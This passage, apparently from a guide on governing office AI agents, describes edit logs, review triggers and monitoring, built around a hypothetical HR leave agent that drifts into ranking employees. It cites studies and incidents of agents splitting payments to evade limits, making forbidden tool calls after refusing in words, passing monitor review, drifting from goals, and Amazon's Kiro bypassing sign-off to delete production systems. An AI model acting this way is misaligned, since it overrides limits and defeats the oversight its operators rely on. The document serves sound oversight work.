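He concludes from this that each control is sufficient alone, but his tests don't show that. He never tested the search restriction without the others, the log by design changes nothing, and stating the purpose once at the start still allowed four breaches. The final check has the best evidence, because it was the only control that blocked anything in the runs where the agent kept trying.

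The experiment is also limited to one invented firm and one task, with data flaws that Voroshilov designed himself. Nearly all the runs used one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Two runs on OpenAI's older GPT-4o showed an effect in the same direction, but both hit a cap on steps before they finished. Voroshilov scored the results alone, developed the controls he was testing, and sells advice on AI governance. He discloses all of this and has published his code and logs. The effect could easily be larger or smaller elsewhere, but adding a sentence to the instructions takes so little effort that even a much smaller effect would justify it.

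In these runs, the pressure came through conversation and nobody edited the agent, so the experiment does not show what happens when the owner rewrites the sentence that states the agent's purpose. The instructions therefore cannot hold the only copy of that sentence. The approver should keep the master copy where the owner can read it but not change it.

### What counts as an edit

An edit log that saves only the versions of an agent's prompt would miss a large share of the changes. In *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026) studied agents that run automatically on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Each agent has a file with one part for its written instructions and another for settings such as when it runs, what permissions it has and which tools it can use. Of 8,575 changes to these files over the agents' first four months, 44.8%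 affected only the settings, 37.8% only the instructions, and 17.3% both. By the fourth month, changes to settings alone made up 71.7% of the total.

Some changes come from outside the organisation. In 108 of the 365 projects that Khelifi and colleagues found, at least one agent's file came from somebody else's project. If the original author changes the file and the project brings in the new version, the agent's job may change without anyone on the project editing it. An office agent may similarly depend on a supplier's template or model. The log should include a supplier's updates, with the supplier's name and the date, even though they aren't owner edits.

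The log must also cover changes made outside the software. HR could carry out edit 8 by telling its officers to stop checking the warnings, without changing the agent's settings. A new target for how many warnings to approve wouldn't show up in the settings either. The same might be true of a redesigned warning form, such as one with a new "pattern of absence" box that managers fill in from the agent's weekly message.

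The agent's owner may not hear about such changes, because other people make them. One solution is for the purpose statement to list every form, meeting and procedure that uses the agent's output, with the person responsible for each. Whoever changes one of these uses then has to add a line to the log. This covers the uses the organisation knows about, but it will not catch a manager who starts using the output somewhere new without telling anyone.

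### What to write down about each edit

Each entry should identify who made the edit and why, give the text or setting before and after, list the purpose fields that the edit touches, and point to a snapshot from which the owner can restore the agent. An entry for edit 6 might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Editor and date | HR systems officer, by name; 14 May |
| Reason | Some managers get a dozen flags a week and want to know which to read first |
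| Before | "Flag any absence that looks unusual." |
| After | "Flag any absence that looks unusual. List the employees concerned, most unusual first." |
| Purpose fields touched | Kind of output: now a ranking of employees. Excluded use: comparing employees |
| Snapshot | Version 6, saved before the edit |

Owners are likely to neglect recording the reason for an edit. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,262 changes to prompts in 243 open-source projects up to August 2024. Programmers on such projects normally write a short message when they save a change. Of 931 messages, only 204 mentioned that a prompt had changed, and 142 of those were as uninformative as "Update prompts". Only the remaining 62, about one in fifteen of all the messages, gave any specific information about the prompt change. The researchers used a language model to pick out the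 relevant messages, so the counts are approximate, and the data predate most of today's agents. Even so, these programmers had a space in which to explain their changes, and an HR team using a settings page may well explain less.

The log should record who wanted each edit and what they will do with the result, because an editor asked only for a reason could write "Improve the summary." For edit 6, an editor answering honestly might write that managers want to know whom to speak to first. The approver would learn much more from that than from the new sentence in the prompt.

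The owner has to name the purpose fields because the prompt's opening lines are a poor guide to what the agent does. Tafreshipour and colleagues sorted 942 of the changes by the part of the prompt they affected. Only two altered the directive, the sentence that sets the main task. About 60% affected other instructions and constraints, and additions of all kinds outnumbered removals by more than three to one. The leave agent's prompt might likewise still open by telling the agent to answer questions about leave after the owner had added, twenty lines below, an instruction to rank employees.

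*Agent READMEs* (2025), a more recent study of the files in which programmers write standing instructions for coding agents, found the same tendency to add. In a sample of 100 updates, 92 changed the instructions in substance. The study counted new instructions in 66 of them and deletions in far fewer. Updates typically came one to three days apart. An owner who edits that often will not fill in a long form each time, so an entry has to take only a minute or two, with the software supplying the date, the editor and the text before and after.

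Copies of the instructions can also diverge. Some projects keep a separate instruction file for each brand of coding agent. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, examined 3,387 instruction files and compared 386 pairs of sections that covered the same topic in two files. In 62 pairs (16.1%), the two sections would have led an agent to behave differently. Some of these differences may be deliberate, since half of all the pairs applied to different parts of a project. But a company that copies its purpose statement into the agent's instructions runs the same risk, and should compare the two whenever either changes.

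Shanto and colleagues also found that, on average across the four file formats they studied, only 18.8% of files had a section on ownership or contacts and 26.6% explained when to update the file. The typical file had a single author. If that person leaves, the next owner may not know why some of the instructions are there or which ones the organisation approved.

A snapshot has to include the agent's instructions, tools, permissions, data connections, memory, user groups, schedule and model version, so that the owner can restore, for example, version 6 of the leave agent. A reviewer can then ask the old and new versions the same questions. Restoring a snapshot does not withdraw a warning that an employee has already received, which is one reason to review the entry before the edit goes live.

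### What the main platforms log, and for how long

Much of this information already exists on the platforms where companies build agents. OpenAI offers some of the fullest records for its workspace agents, which teams build and share inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), customers on its Enterprise and Edu plans can retrieve the full configuration of every agent, a log of every change and a trace of every run. Builders can also view earlier versions and republish one.

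OpenAI keeps the log for 30 days, according to its *Compliance API documentation*, after which customers have only what they have downloaded. Smaller companies on the Business plan can also build agents but cannot use this compliance service. Deleting an agent is permanent, so a company that wants to keep evidence of what a retired agent did should export its configuration first.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes an approval setting that should have its own line in any edit log. By default, an agent asks a person before it sends, edits, posts or deletes anything through a connected app. For some apps, the builder can change this to "Never ask", which would remove a human step, much as edit 8 did. According to the same page, everyone who can chat with an agent can also view its instructions and tools. If the company published the leave agent's purpose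 statement, employees could therefore compare the agent with it themselves.

The audit log in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, records when somebody creates, changes, shares or publishes an agent. It also covers changes to an agent's parts, such as the topics it handles. Microsoft's list of the fields in each record includes the user, the time and details of the properties that changed, but not the reason for the change. Microsoft keeps these records for 180 days by default, and customers can set policies to keep them for up to ten years.

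Other Microsoft agents may have less complete audit records. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, reports tests in which the log captured administrators' actions only for agents built in Copilot Studio. Even for those agents, Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that some documented events went unrecorded for weeks in 2025 and that two were still logged unreliably the following March. An owner can check for such gaps by making a harmless edit and looking for it in the log a day later.

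ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle internal requests, keeps versions of an agent's "List of steps", the field that holds its main instructions. *Version control for AI agents and agentic workflows* explains how to name a version, test it and go back to an earlier one. A company using the software could put a short reason for the edit in the version's name. But the page describes versions of only this field, so the company would need another record for changes to tools, data and users.

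Anthropic, the maker of Claude, lets an organisation's owners export audit logs for the past 180 days, but the logs omit the titles and content of chats and projects. Anthropic says Enterprise customers can also retrieve a feed of administrators' actions and configuration changes through a separate service.

These retention periods are short compared with the time an agent takes to drift. If the leave agent's owner makes one edit a month, the record of edit 1 is seven months old by edit 8. It would have disappeared under Microsoft's default, and OpenAI's log would cover only the latest edit or two. The company should export the agent's full configuration on the day it approves the agent, keep that export for as long as the agent runs, and copy the platform's log into its own at least once a month.

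### Finding agents that nobody registered

Purpose statements and edit logs cover only registered agents. An organisation also needs an inventory of all its agents that records each one's owner, approver, purpose statement and current version. To find agents missing from the inventory, somebody has to compare it with lists kept for other reasons, such as the platform's own list of agents, the accounts with access to HR records, and invoices from AI suppliers. Any agent found this way needs an owner and a purpose statement, or should be switched off.

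Copying an agent can easily create an unregistered one. On OpenAI's platform, a builder can duplicate an agent to adapt it to a different task. A warehouse manager might copy the leave agent and attach a spreadsheet of his team's absences. The copy would have no purpose statement, even though the original would still match its own. An inventory should therefore treat every duplicate as a new agent.

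A platform's own list of agents may be incomplete. OpenAI lets administrators see which agents exist and how people use them, but Microsoft acknowledges in a support article that its audit logs show only a subset of the agents created in Copilot Studio, and that an agent's listed owner may not be the person who created it. An organisation that relied on those logs alone would miss some agents and could send questions about others to the wrong person.

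The same kind of comparison can find edits that nobody logged. *Spec*, an unofficial playbook for financial firms that use Microsoft's agents, starts from an inventory and calls for an alert whenever a new version of an agent appears without an approved change request. It also sets a baseline for each agent of permitted tools, data sources, types of action and volume of activity. Software can check all of these, but the baseline does not cover whom the output is about or what people do with it, so the leave agent could stay within every limit at edit 5. The alert about an unapproved version would still tell someone about the edit, and the purpose statement would help that person see why it matters.

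There is little evidence on how well agent inventories work. Voroshilov counts agents running without the organisation's knowledge among the main ways small firms fail, but he could not test an inventory by simulating a single agent. An entry can also be out of date, as the public notice for SAVE was for months after the service expanded. Each entry should therefore include the date when somebody last compared it with the running agent.

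## Choosing which edits must stop for a check

An edit log records what an owner changed, but if nobody reads the entry until the edit is live, the agent may already have affected someone. Somebody therefore has to decide before release how much attention each edit needs. Many edits, such as a corrected holiday date, need only a log entry, and the owner can release them at once. Others need a quick check, in which someone outside the owner's team looks at that one edit and approves it, refuses it or sends it on. A few need a full re-review, which assesses the whole agent as if for the first time.

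### Seven questions for the owner

The questions below follow the pattern of FDA's questions about device software, but concern consequential decisions instead of physical injury. The owner answers them in order and stops at the first yes. They cover only what a single edit adds, so an organisation also needs a threshold for the combined effect of several edits.

A yes to any of these means a full re-review:

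1. Does the agent start to judge, score or rank people?
2. Does its output enter a process that decides something about them?
3. Does the edit remove or weaken a human step?

If the answer to all three is no, a yes to any of these means a quick check:

4. Does the agent gain sensitive data?
5. Does it gain a tool that acts as well as reads?
6. Does it gain a new group of users?
7. Does it start to produce output about named people other than the person asking?

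If all seven answers are no, the owner logs the edit and releases it.

Judging people comes first because a judgement can influence whoever reads it, even if no official procedure mentions it. A manager who sees the same name at the top of a list every week will probably start to treat that employee differently.

The second question is needed because an agent can contribute to a decision without judging anyone. If HR copies each employee's total days of absence from the agent's output into a spreadsheet for choosing redundancies, someone may lose their job partly because of a number the agent supplied. The owner may have to ask the people who receive the output what they do with it.

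The question about human steps comes from FDA's question about safeguards. Weakening a human step matters as much as removing it. An officer who goes from checking five warnings an hour to thirty still signs each one, but has far less time to notice a mistake.

Sensitive data gets a quick check because access makes later edits easier, as it did once the leave agent could read HR records.

An agent may also behave differently once it can act. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested two language models on simulated bank transfers, with a limit of $1,000 per payment and a ban on splitting larger sums. When Llama 3.1 could only reply in text, it never gave advice that broke the rules. Given a payment tool, it broke or tried to break the same rules in 63% of the baseline cases and 85% of the ambiguously worded ones. In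 one example, a model refused in conversation to send $2,000 but made two $1,000 payments once it had the tool. The other model, Mistral 7B, followed the rules in the baseline cases but broke them in 76% of the ambiguous ones. Both models are old by current standards and the test covered a single task, so the percentages may not apply to a modern office agent. But an owner can't assume that an agent that answers carefully will be as careful with a tool.

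New users matter because they may find useful evidence in an answer that was harmless to earlier readers. The last question identifies when an agent starts reporting on someone who isn't in the conversation and can't correct it.

### The leave agent's eight edits

The table applies the questions to each edit, supposing that the earlier ones went ahead.

| Edit | What the owner proposes | Answer that decides | Outcome |
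|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read access to HR records | Sensitive data, including sick leave | Quick check |
| 2 | Line managers as users | A new group of users | Quick check |
| 3 | Summaries of a named employee's absences | Output about someone other than the person asking | Quick check |
| 4 | The same summaries every week | No to all seven | Log only |
| 5 | Flags on unusual absences | The agent judges people | Full re-review |
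| 6 | A ranking of flagged employees | The agent ranks people | Full re-review |
| 7 | A pre-filled warning form | The output enters a disciplinary process | Full re-review |
| 8 | No HR sign-off for employees at the top of the ranking | The edit removes a human step | Full re-review |

A quick check of edit 3 could be as short as asking the agent to summarise the absences of four or five invented employees, one of whom is away every second Thursday. If the summaries contain only dates and totals, the checker can approve the edit. If the agent remarks on the Thursday pattern, it has begun to judge people and the edit needs a re-review.

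The outcome for edit 4 is the most debatable. Managers can already get these summaries, so if the agent posts them in the same chat window, nothing on the list has changed. But if the owner has to give the agent an email tool, the agent gains a tool that lets it take actions, so the edit needs a quick check.

Some evidence suggests that schedules deserve more caution when an agent can act. In *CONTRA*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) searched for ordinary-looking settings that would lead personal-assistant agents to do something harmful. In 68.7% of the successful cases, the search had changed the file listing the tasks an agent carries out at regular intervals. Agents working from that file tended not to contact the user for confirmation. Those agents could delete files and send messages, whereas the leave agent at edit 4 only reports. An organisation with more powerful agents could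 reasonably add an eighth question, on whether the agent will now act without anyone asking it to.

Edit 5 would still need a re-review if its owner added a sentence telling the agent to be fair and not to jump to conclusions, because the agent would still be judging people. The sentence may be worth adding anyway. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found that safety reminders in the instructions reduced unsafe behaviour in most of the models it tested, but unevenly across models and types of risk.

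### Why the size of an edit is a poor guide

None of the seven questions is about the size of the edit. A single line can have a large effect, so reviewing only long edits could miss important changes.

In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the standing instructions of Claude Code, its programming agent, to make the agent less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. After users complained that the agent's work had become worse, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, both with a new model released on the same day as the line and with the previous model. Anthropic traced the complaints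 to this line and two other changes, and withdrew the line four days after adding it.

Adding a few sentences to an agent's instructions can sometimes change its behaviour more than replacing its model. Cartagena and Teixeira (*Mind the GAP*, 2026) gave six models tools and asked them to do things their roles did not permit, often using a trick to get round their safety training. They counted how often each model avoided every forbidden tool call. With neutral instructions, five of the six did so in 21% to 33% of cases, so swapping one of these five for another would have changed the rate by at most 12 percentage points. For one of the five, GPT-5.2, adding three sentences that told it to check that each action was authorised raised the rate from 31% to 73%, while adding three that encouraged it to use its tools lowered it to 16%. One of the encouraging sentences was "Use all available tools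 to provide the most complete answer possible". An HR team could easily write something similar after complaints about incomplete answers.

The sixth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, avoided forbidden calls in 80% of cases with neutral instructions, largely because it often used no tools at all. Switching from GPT-5.2 to that model would have raised the avoidance rate by 49 points, slightly more than the 42 points GPT-5.2 gained from the sentences about authorisation. The requests were deliberate attempts at misuse, so these percentages don't carry over to ordinary office work. The direction of an edit's effect can also be hard to predict. The sentences that encouraged tool use raised DeepSeek V3.2's avoidance rate from 21% to 50% because the model then used its tools less, for unexplained reasons.

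Long edits, however, can have little effect on a model's output. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), participants revised a model's instructions, and the researchers compared its output on 20 test questions before and after. In the baseline condition, the revisions changed an average of 3.25 outputs, and four participants' revisions changed none.

The owner would answer no to all seven questions about a new model from the supplier, unless testing showed a change in what the agent does. The owner should therefore run the agent's usual test questions before switching. If the new model starts to comment on people's absence patterns, the answer to the first question becomes yes. If the agent has a memory, the test should include its record of earlier sessions, because a test with an empty memory could miss habits the new model picks up from that record. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) found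 signs of this effect. In a shopping task, a small model mentioned budgets and checked its work more often after it inherited a larger model's history.

### Relying on the owner's answers

The simplest way to apply the questions is to put them on a form that the owner fills in before each edit. The owner knows why the edit is needed and what people will do with the result, and software can't read either from the settings. But the owner also wants the edit to go live, and may see it as only a convenience.

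Self-reporting can fail badly, as it did in California. A 2023 state law requires an annual inventory of "high-risk" automated systems, meaning those that assist or replace human decisions with serious effects on people. For the first inventory, officials sent state agencies the legal definition and asked them to report any systems that met it. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) recorded replies from 198 of 204 agencies, none of which reported one. The department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six in use the following year. Some were years old. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) noted that the prison service had used one of them, COMPAS, to score inmates for at least a decade, and that the state's employment department had used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people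 at the end of 2020.

KPBS reported that the department attributed the longer list to closer questioning. It asked agencies, for example, whether they had switched on the automated features, whether the output affected individuals, and whether staff used a simple output to make immediate decisions. These questions are easier to answer honestly than whether a system is "high-risk", and the questions for an agent's owner should be just as concrete. Even an HR officer who sincerely believed that edit 6 was not high-risk would find it hard to deny that it ranks employees.

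However, the California Department of Technology describes interviewing only the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Such interviews can identify systems wrongly reported as high-risk, and six agencies withdrew seven systems, including two transport tools that inform research and make no decisions about individuals. But the interviews would miss a high-risk system at an agency that reported none. Someone outside the owner's team should therefore also read a sample of the edits that owners marked "log only", perhaps one in ten, and answer the questions again without seeing the owner's answers.

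An inventory of whole systems is only a rough guide to how people would answer questions about single edits. Still, the second inventory includes one project similar to the leave agent. In 2025 a campus of California State University tried a customised GPT that helped identify job applicants who met the minimum qualifications. Its only listed safeguard was human review, and the university ended the trial that October.

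### Detecting changes in tools and permissions

Software can compare an agent's settings before and after an edit without relying on the owner's opinion. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) wrote structured descriptions of 13 open-source agents, with fields such as tools, permissions, memory, logging and human approvals. They then made 33 random changes to these descriptions, such as adding a tool, widening a permission or removing an approval. Their program found all 33 changes and identified the type of each.

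A perfect score is less impressive here because every change was already written in a labelled field. The test did not check whether the descriptions matched the running agents. If an owner widens an agent's access but forgets to update its description, the program cannot detect the change. A platform can avoid this problem by generating the description from the live settings.

Such a program would probably detect that the leave agent gained HR records at edit 1 and a weekly schedule at edit 4. It would detect edit 2 if the description included the list of users, and edit 7 if the agent needed permission to write to the warning form. But it would reveal little about edits 3, 5 and 6, which only change the instructions. Dutta and Moharir record instructions as a hash, a short code that changes whenever the text does. The hash would change whether the owner told the agent to rank employees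 or just corrected a spelling mistake. The program would detect edit 8 only if the HR sign-off were a setting in the software.

Security checks have a similar limitation. *Agent Audit* (2026) presents a tool that inspects an agent's code and tool configuration for security risks during the release process. The tool could stop an owner from connecting an unsafe tool, but a secure agent can still rank the wrong people.

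*Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for financial institutions, is stricter and requires validation of every edit to an agent's standing instructions. Each time the agent runs, software compares the hash of its current instructions with the approved hash and, if they differ, suspends the agent until someone has reviewed the change. This would have stopped edits 3, 5 and 6. It would also have suspended the leave agent over a missing comma, and it could suspend coding agents every few days, since their instruction files often change that frequently. An office could keep the comparison but replace the automatic suspension with an alert to someone outside the owner's team whenever the hash changes without a log entry.

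A hash of the owner's text doesn't cover everything the model reads. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined 1,886 releases of five coding agents and found that suppliers also revise instructions outside the main system prompt, often without documenting why. The comparison should use the full text the model receives if the platform can show it.

### Asking a language model to compare the instructions

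A hash reduces sentences to a code, but a language model can read them. Given the purpose statement, the old and new instructions and the seven questions, it could answer each question and quote the words that justify every yes. For edit 6, it would only have to pick out "most unusual first". Current models can surely do that, but a harder case might be "Help managers decide whom to speak to", which requires a judgement without using any word for one.

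There seems to be no published test of how well models detect purpose drift in this way. The nearest evidence, from searches for malicious content, suggests caution. Nöther and colleagues studied the 473 most popular skills in a public library. Skills are files that tell an agent how to use an outside service. For each skill, an automated search looked for settings that would lead an agent to do harm without being asked. It found at least one harmful action for 75.1% of the skills. A separate language model read the settings that had led to harmful actions and rated 91.8% of them benign.

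One of the searches added two principles to an agent's description of its character, "Be proactive in environment optimization" and "Eliminate Friction", and scheduled a regular check for missing software. The agent then kept installing programs without asking its user. A reviewer reading any one of these additions alone would have had little reason to object. Changing one file was rarely enough, and most successful searches changed two or three. A model that compares instructions therefore needs the agent's whole configuration as well as the edited sentence.

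Reading an agent's files can miss behaviour that appears when somebody runs it. In a comparison on 100 skills, a malware scanner flagged 15% and a language model that read the skill files flagged 38%, while running the agents with different settings produced harmful actions for 80%. These figures don't measure the same thing, because the scans looked for hidden malicious instructions. The runs were also part of a deliberate search for harmful actions, so the results don't show how often an ordinary owner's edits lead to harm.

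A reviewing model also needs enough context. While investigating the complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic asked two of its models to review code containing a separate fault that several human and automated reviews had missed. Opus 4.7 found the fault when it had all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Today's models would probably do better, but no model can find edit 8 if that edit never appears in the agent's files.

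When an edit changes the instructions, the software can also give the old and new versions of the agent the same invented records and show a person where their outputs differ. The comparison should include each version's tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira recorded 219 cases in which a model refused a request in words but made a forbidden tool call anyway, even though its instructions stressed safety.

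The three methods miss different edits, so it makes sense to combine them and apply the strictest result. If the owner answers no to every question but the model detects a ranking, the edit waits for a check. The software should not be able to overrule an owner who has answered yes.

### Delay and unregistered tools

The main objection to requiring checks is that they slow down useful work. If HR has to wait a fortnight for permission to improve a summary, a manager may paste the absence records into a personal AI account instead. The company would then have no purpose statement or log for that use, and would probably never find out about it. That could be worse than letting a doubtful edit through. It is hard to know how often this happens, because organisations have no records of tools they don't know about.

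An organisation that requires checks on too many edits to its agents may face a backlash like the one FDA met over device changes. In 2011 FDA issued draft guidance on which changes to a device need a new submission. According to the National Law Review, the draft drew such strong objections that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it and start again. The final version came six years later. In its guidance on software changes, FDA describes its approach as "least burdensome" and says it does not intend any significant change of policy.

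Few edits are likely to meet a trigger, because routine maintenance such as correcting dates, rewording confusing answers and adding published policies does not. Seven of the leave agent's eight edits would have stopped for a check, but those edits illustrate drift and are not typical of routine maintenance. A company can test the questions before adopting them by applying them to the last fifty edits in its log. If a large share would have needed a re-review, either the questions are too broad for that company or its agents' jobs really are changing.

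The checks also have to be fast. A company could promise an answer to every quick check within one working day and name a deputy for when the checker is away. If the deadline passes, the request should go to the checker's manager rather than be approved automatically, which would let the edit go live unchecked. Owners can also save time by separating edits that don't depend on each other. A corrected holiday date can then go live today, even if the owner wrote it in the same sitting as a ranking of employees that has to wait for a check.

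An approver can remove the wait for predictable changes by approving them in advance, an approach modelled on FDA's change control plans. For example, the approver could let the owner add languages, public holidays and published staff policies whenever the agent passes a fixed set of tests. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and releases riskier changes gradually. Automated tests like these make it practical to examine even small edits. But they mostly measure how well an agent does its approved job, so passing them should clear an edit only if the edit stays within the purpose statement.

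A re-review will always take longer, and the HR team would have had to wait for one at edit 5, but it need not have waited four times. If the team had explained then that it hoped to rank employees and fill in warning forms, a single re-review could have covered all of it. If the reviewers had refused, they could still have offered the managers a calendar of who is away, without reasons or flags. That would have met the managers' original need, which was to plan cover, and made them less likely to build a private tool.

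## Watching for new uses that no edit reveals

The seven questions apply only when somebody proposes an edit, but people can start using an agent for something new while its settings stay the same. Suppose the company stopped editing the leave agent after edit 3. Managers can ask it for a summary of a named employee's absences, and a quick check has confirmed that the summaries contain only dates and totals.

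### How use changes while the settings stay the same

A manager who has been reading these summaries one at a time might ask the agent, "Which three people on my team have been off most this year?" The agent can work this out from the records it has, so unless its instructions or permissions prevent it, it will give her much the same ranking that edit 6 would have added. If she mentions this to other managers, the practice could spread across the company within weeks without appearing in the edit log.

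New users bring new requests too. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported that non-developers were the fastest-growing group using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, although software was still its main use. If the leave agent is open to all staff, a department that has never used it can start without the owner adding anyone.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a study by a Stanford University lab, which found people delegating consequential tasks in over half of the Claude conversations it analysed. The lab counted any work that affects others or is hard to undo as consequential, a much broader category than decisions about someone's job or benefits. The conversations also came from individual accounts, not company ones, so the share could be quite different for an office agent.

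An agent with a memory can change its behavior based on what it stores. It might note that one manager likes to compare her staff, and begin adding comparisons to her summaries without being asked. The supplier can also update the underlying model, and the new version may include patterns that the old one left out. Testing a new model before switching to it helps only if the supplier gives notice of the update.

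Finally, staff may stop questioning the output. An HR officer who has checked the agent's summaries against the records for six months and found no mistakes will probably check fewer of them. The summaries haven't changed, but an error in one is now more likely to affect somebody.

### What public incident reports record

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, the taxonomy of failures between people and agents, gives some idea of how agents change in use. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University searched 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents. They looked for the names of 98 agent products, records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They found 979 records, or 950 without duplicates.

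The researchers then checked each record against the news reports behind it and excluded 255. Of these, 135 did not involve a real agent by the researchers' definition, 52 involved no actual failure, and in 68 the failure did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. That left 695 incidents. To estimate what the search had missed, they screened 280 of the records it had not picked up and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 relevant incidents.

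They sorted each of the 695 incidents into one or more of 12 kinds of failure. They classed 56 as accumulated behavioural drift, in which an agent moves away from its intended role, or from what its user now wants, over repeated interaction. In 43 of the 56, a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and the drift came mostly from what the agent had retained from earlier exchanges. For example, ChatGPT began addressing users by first names it had inferred, including some users who had switched its memory off.

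The other 13 involved agents that did more on their own. In one, a Claude agent ran an office vending business, and customers repeatedly talked it into cutting prices and giving stock away. Within three weeks it had set prices to zero, bought a live fish and gone broke.

In another 44 incidents, authority stretched beyond its original purpose, and 28 of these involved the more autonomous agents. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. It bypassed the two-person sign-off normally required for production changes, then deleted and recreated part of the system, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. An office agent could inherit access in the same way. If the leave agent takes on each user's access rights, it may be able to read disciplinary files when the head of HR uses it, even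 though nobody decided to connect it to those files.

These counts describe what journalists and campaigners reported, so the 56 incidents don't mean that 8% of agents drift. They probably also leave out the most ordinary kind of purpose drift. When a manager asks for a ranking of employees and gets a correct one, neither she nor the agent has failed, and the employees may never know the ranking exists.

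### What goal drift experiments add

Experiments on goal drift can test how an agent's history affects its behaviour. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as keeping the portfolio's carbon emissions low, while emails and news stories contained arguments for a competing one, such as profit. No message included an instruction to change the goal.

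The researchers measured how much of its budget each agent invested in line with its goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the agent's drift score was 0.2. All four models drifted to some extent. They scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the instructions told them to maximise profits, but drifted less when the instructions added that this was their only goal.

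Agents also drifted when they had to pursue another goal temporarily and then return to the original one, and they drifted more the longer they had pursued the other goal. Filling the same space with meaningless text had much less effect, so the length of the history does not explain the result. The researchers suspect that the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions, though they call their evidence only suggestive. If they are right, an agent whose memory is full of comparisons between employees may be more inclined to make another.

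A better model may not solve this. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, newer models took over the fund after an older one had drifted for 30 steps. Several that had resisted pressure on their own continued the older model's drift, and only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across all the tests. When the researchers rewrote the goal in the instructions partway through another test, two models, including the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently kept pursuing the old goal. An owner who discovers drift and tightens the instructions should therefore also clear the agent's history, or at least test the new instructions with the old history in place.

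These experiments reveal little about whether an agent's purpose is acceptable. In one version of *Inherited Goal Drift*, agents ordered the queue in a simulated emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Patients died, and administrators sent messages urging the agents to treat the sickest first. Most of the recent models kept to their instructions and so received low drift scores. An agent that treated the sickest first would have counted as drifting, because the score measures obedience to the current goal, whoever set it. The simulated agents also had no users looking for new things to do with them. To find out whether users are doing this, an organisation has to look at real requests.

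### Reading a random sample

The simplest way to monitor an agent is to read some of its requests. Each week, someone outside the owner's team draws a random sample of requests and answers from the agent's log and compares them with the purpose statement. She notes who asked, whom the answer was about, what kind of answer it was and, where possible, what it was for. She sends anything outside the approved purpose to the person who does the quick checks.

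The number of requests she needs to read depends on how rare the new use is. If it makes up a share *p* of all requests, the chance that a random sample of *n* requests contains no example of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a use that makes up 0.5% of requests, a sample of 100 gives a 39% chance of seeing it, and reaching 95% takes a sample of 598.

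| Share of requests | Sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |

A reviewer who reads 50 requests a week would need twelve weeks to read 598, and by then managers could have been acting on rankings for most of a quarter.

She can find rare uses faster by sampling more heavily where they are likely to occur. Suppose the leave agent receives 10,000 requests a week, 1,000 of them from managers, and 20 of the managers' requests contribute to a consequential decision. Those 20 are 0.2% of all requests but 2% of the managers' requests, so reading 149 of the managers' requests gives her the same chance of finding at least one as reading 1,497 from everyone. She should still read some requests from other staff, because her guess about where to look could be wrong.

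Sampling throughout the year is better than reading one large batch because some uses are seasonal. For example, managers may ask for comparisons only before pay reviews or redundancies. Anthropic (2026) now samples Claude conversations every day, which lets it study daily and hourly patterns.

The formula holds only if the reviewer recognises a new use when she sees it. A request to summarise someone's absences looks the same whether the manager is planning cover or building a case for dismissal. The reviewer therefore needs to ask a few managers what they did with the agent's answers.

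### Sorting every request automatically

A language model can read every request and flag those that seem to contribute to a consequential decision, so that a person has to read only the flagged ones. Two figures describe its accuracy: sensitivity, the share of consequential requests it flags, and specificity, the share of other requests it does not flag.

With 10,000 requests a week, 20 of them consequential, a sorter with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would produce roughly these results:

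| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | 118 | 9,882 | 10,000 |

Only 18 of the 118 flags, about 15%, are real. The sorter is wrong about 1% of the ordinary requests, but there are so many that false alarms outnumber real cases by more than five to one. At two minutes each, the flags would take a reviewer about four hours a week, and after dozens of false alarms she might start dismissing them without much thought. If the company raised specificity to 99.9%, there would be about 28 flags, including the same 18 real ones.

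The company has to measure sensitivity on its own agent. An easy way is to invent 100 clearly consequential requests, run them through the sorter and count how many it flags. Reading the unflagged requests is a poor way, because only two of the 9,882 are consequential. The invented requests should resemble what managers actually type. When Anthropic let outside researchers classify Claude conversations, the researchers first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

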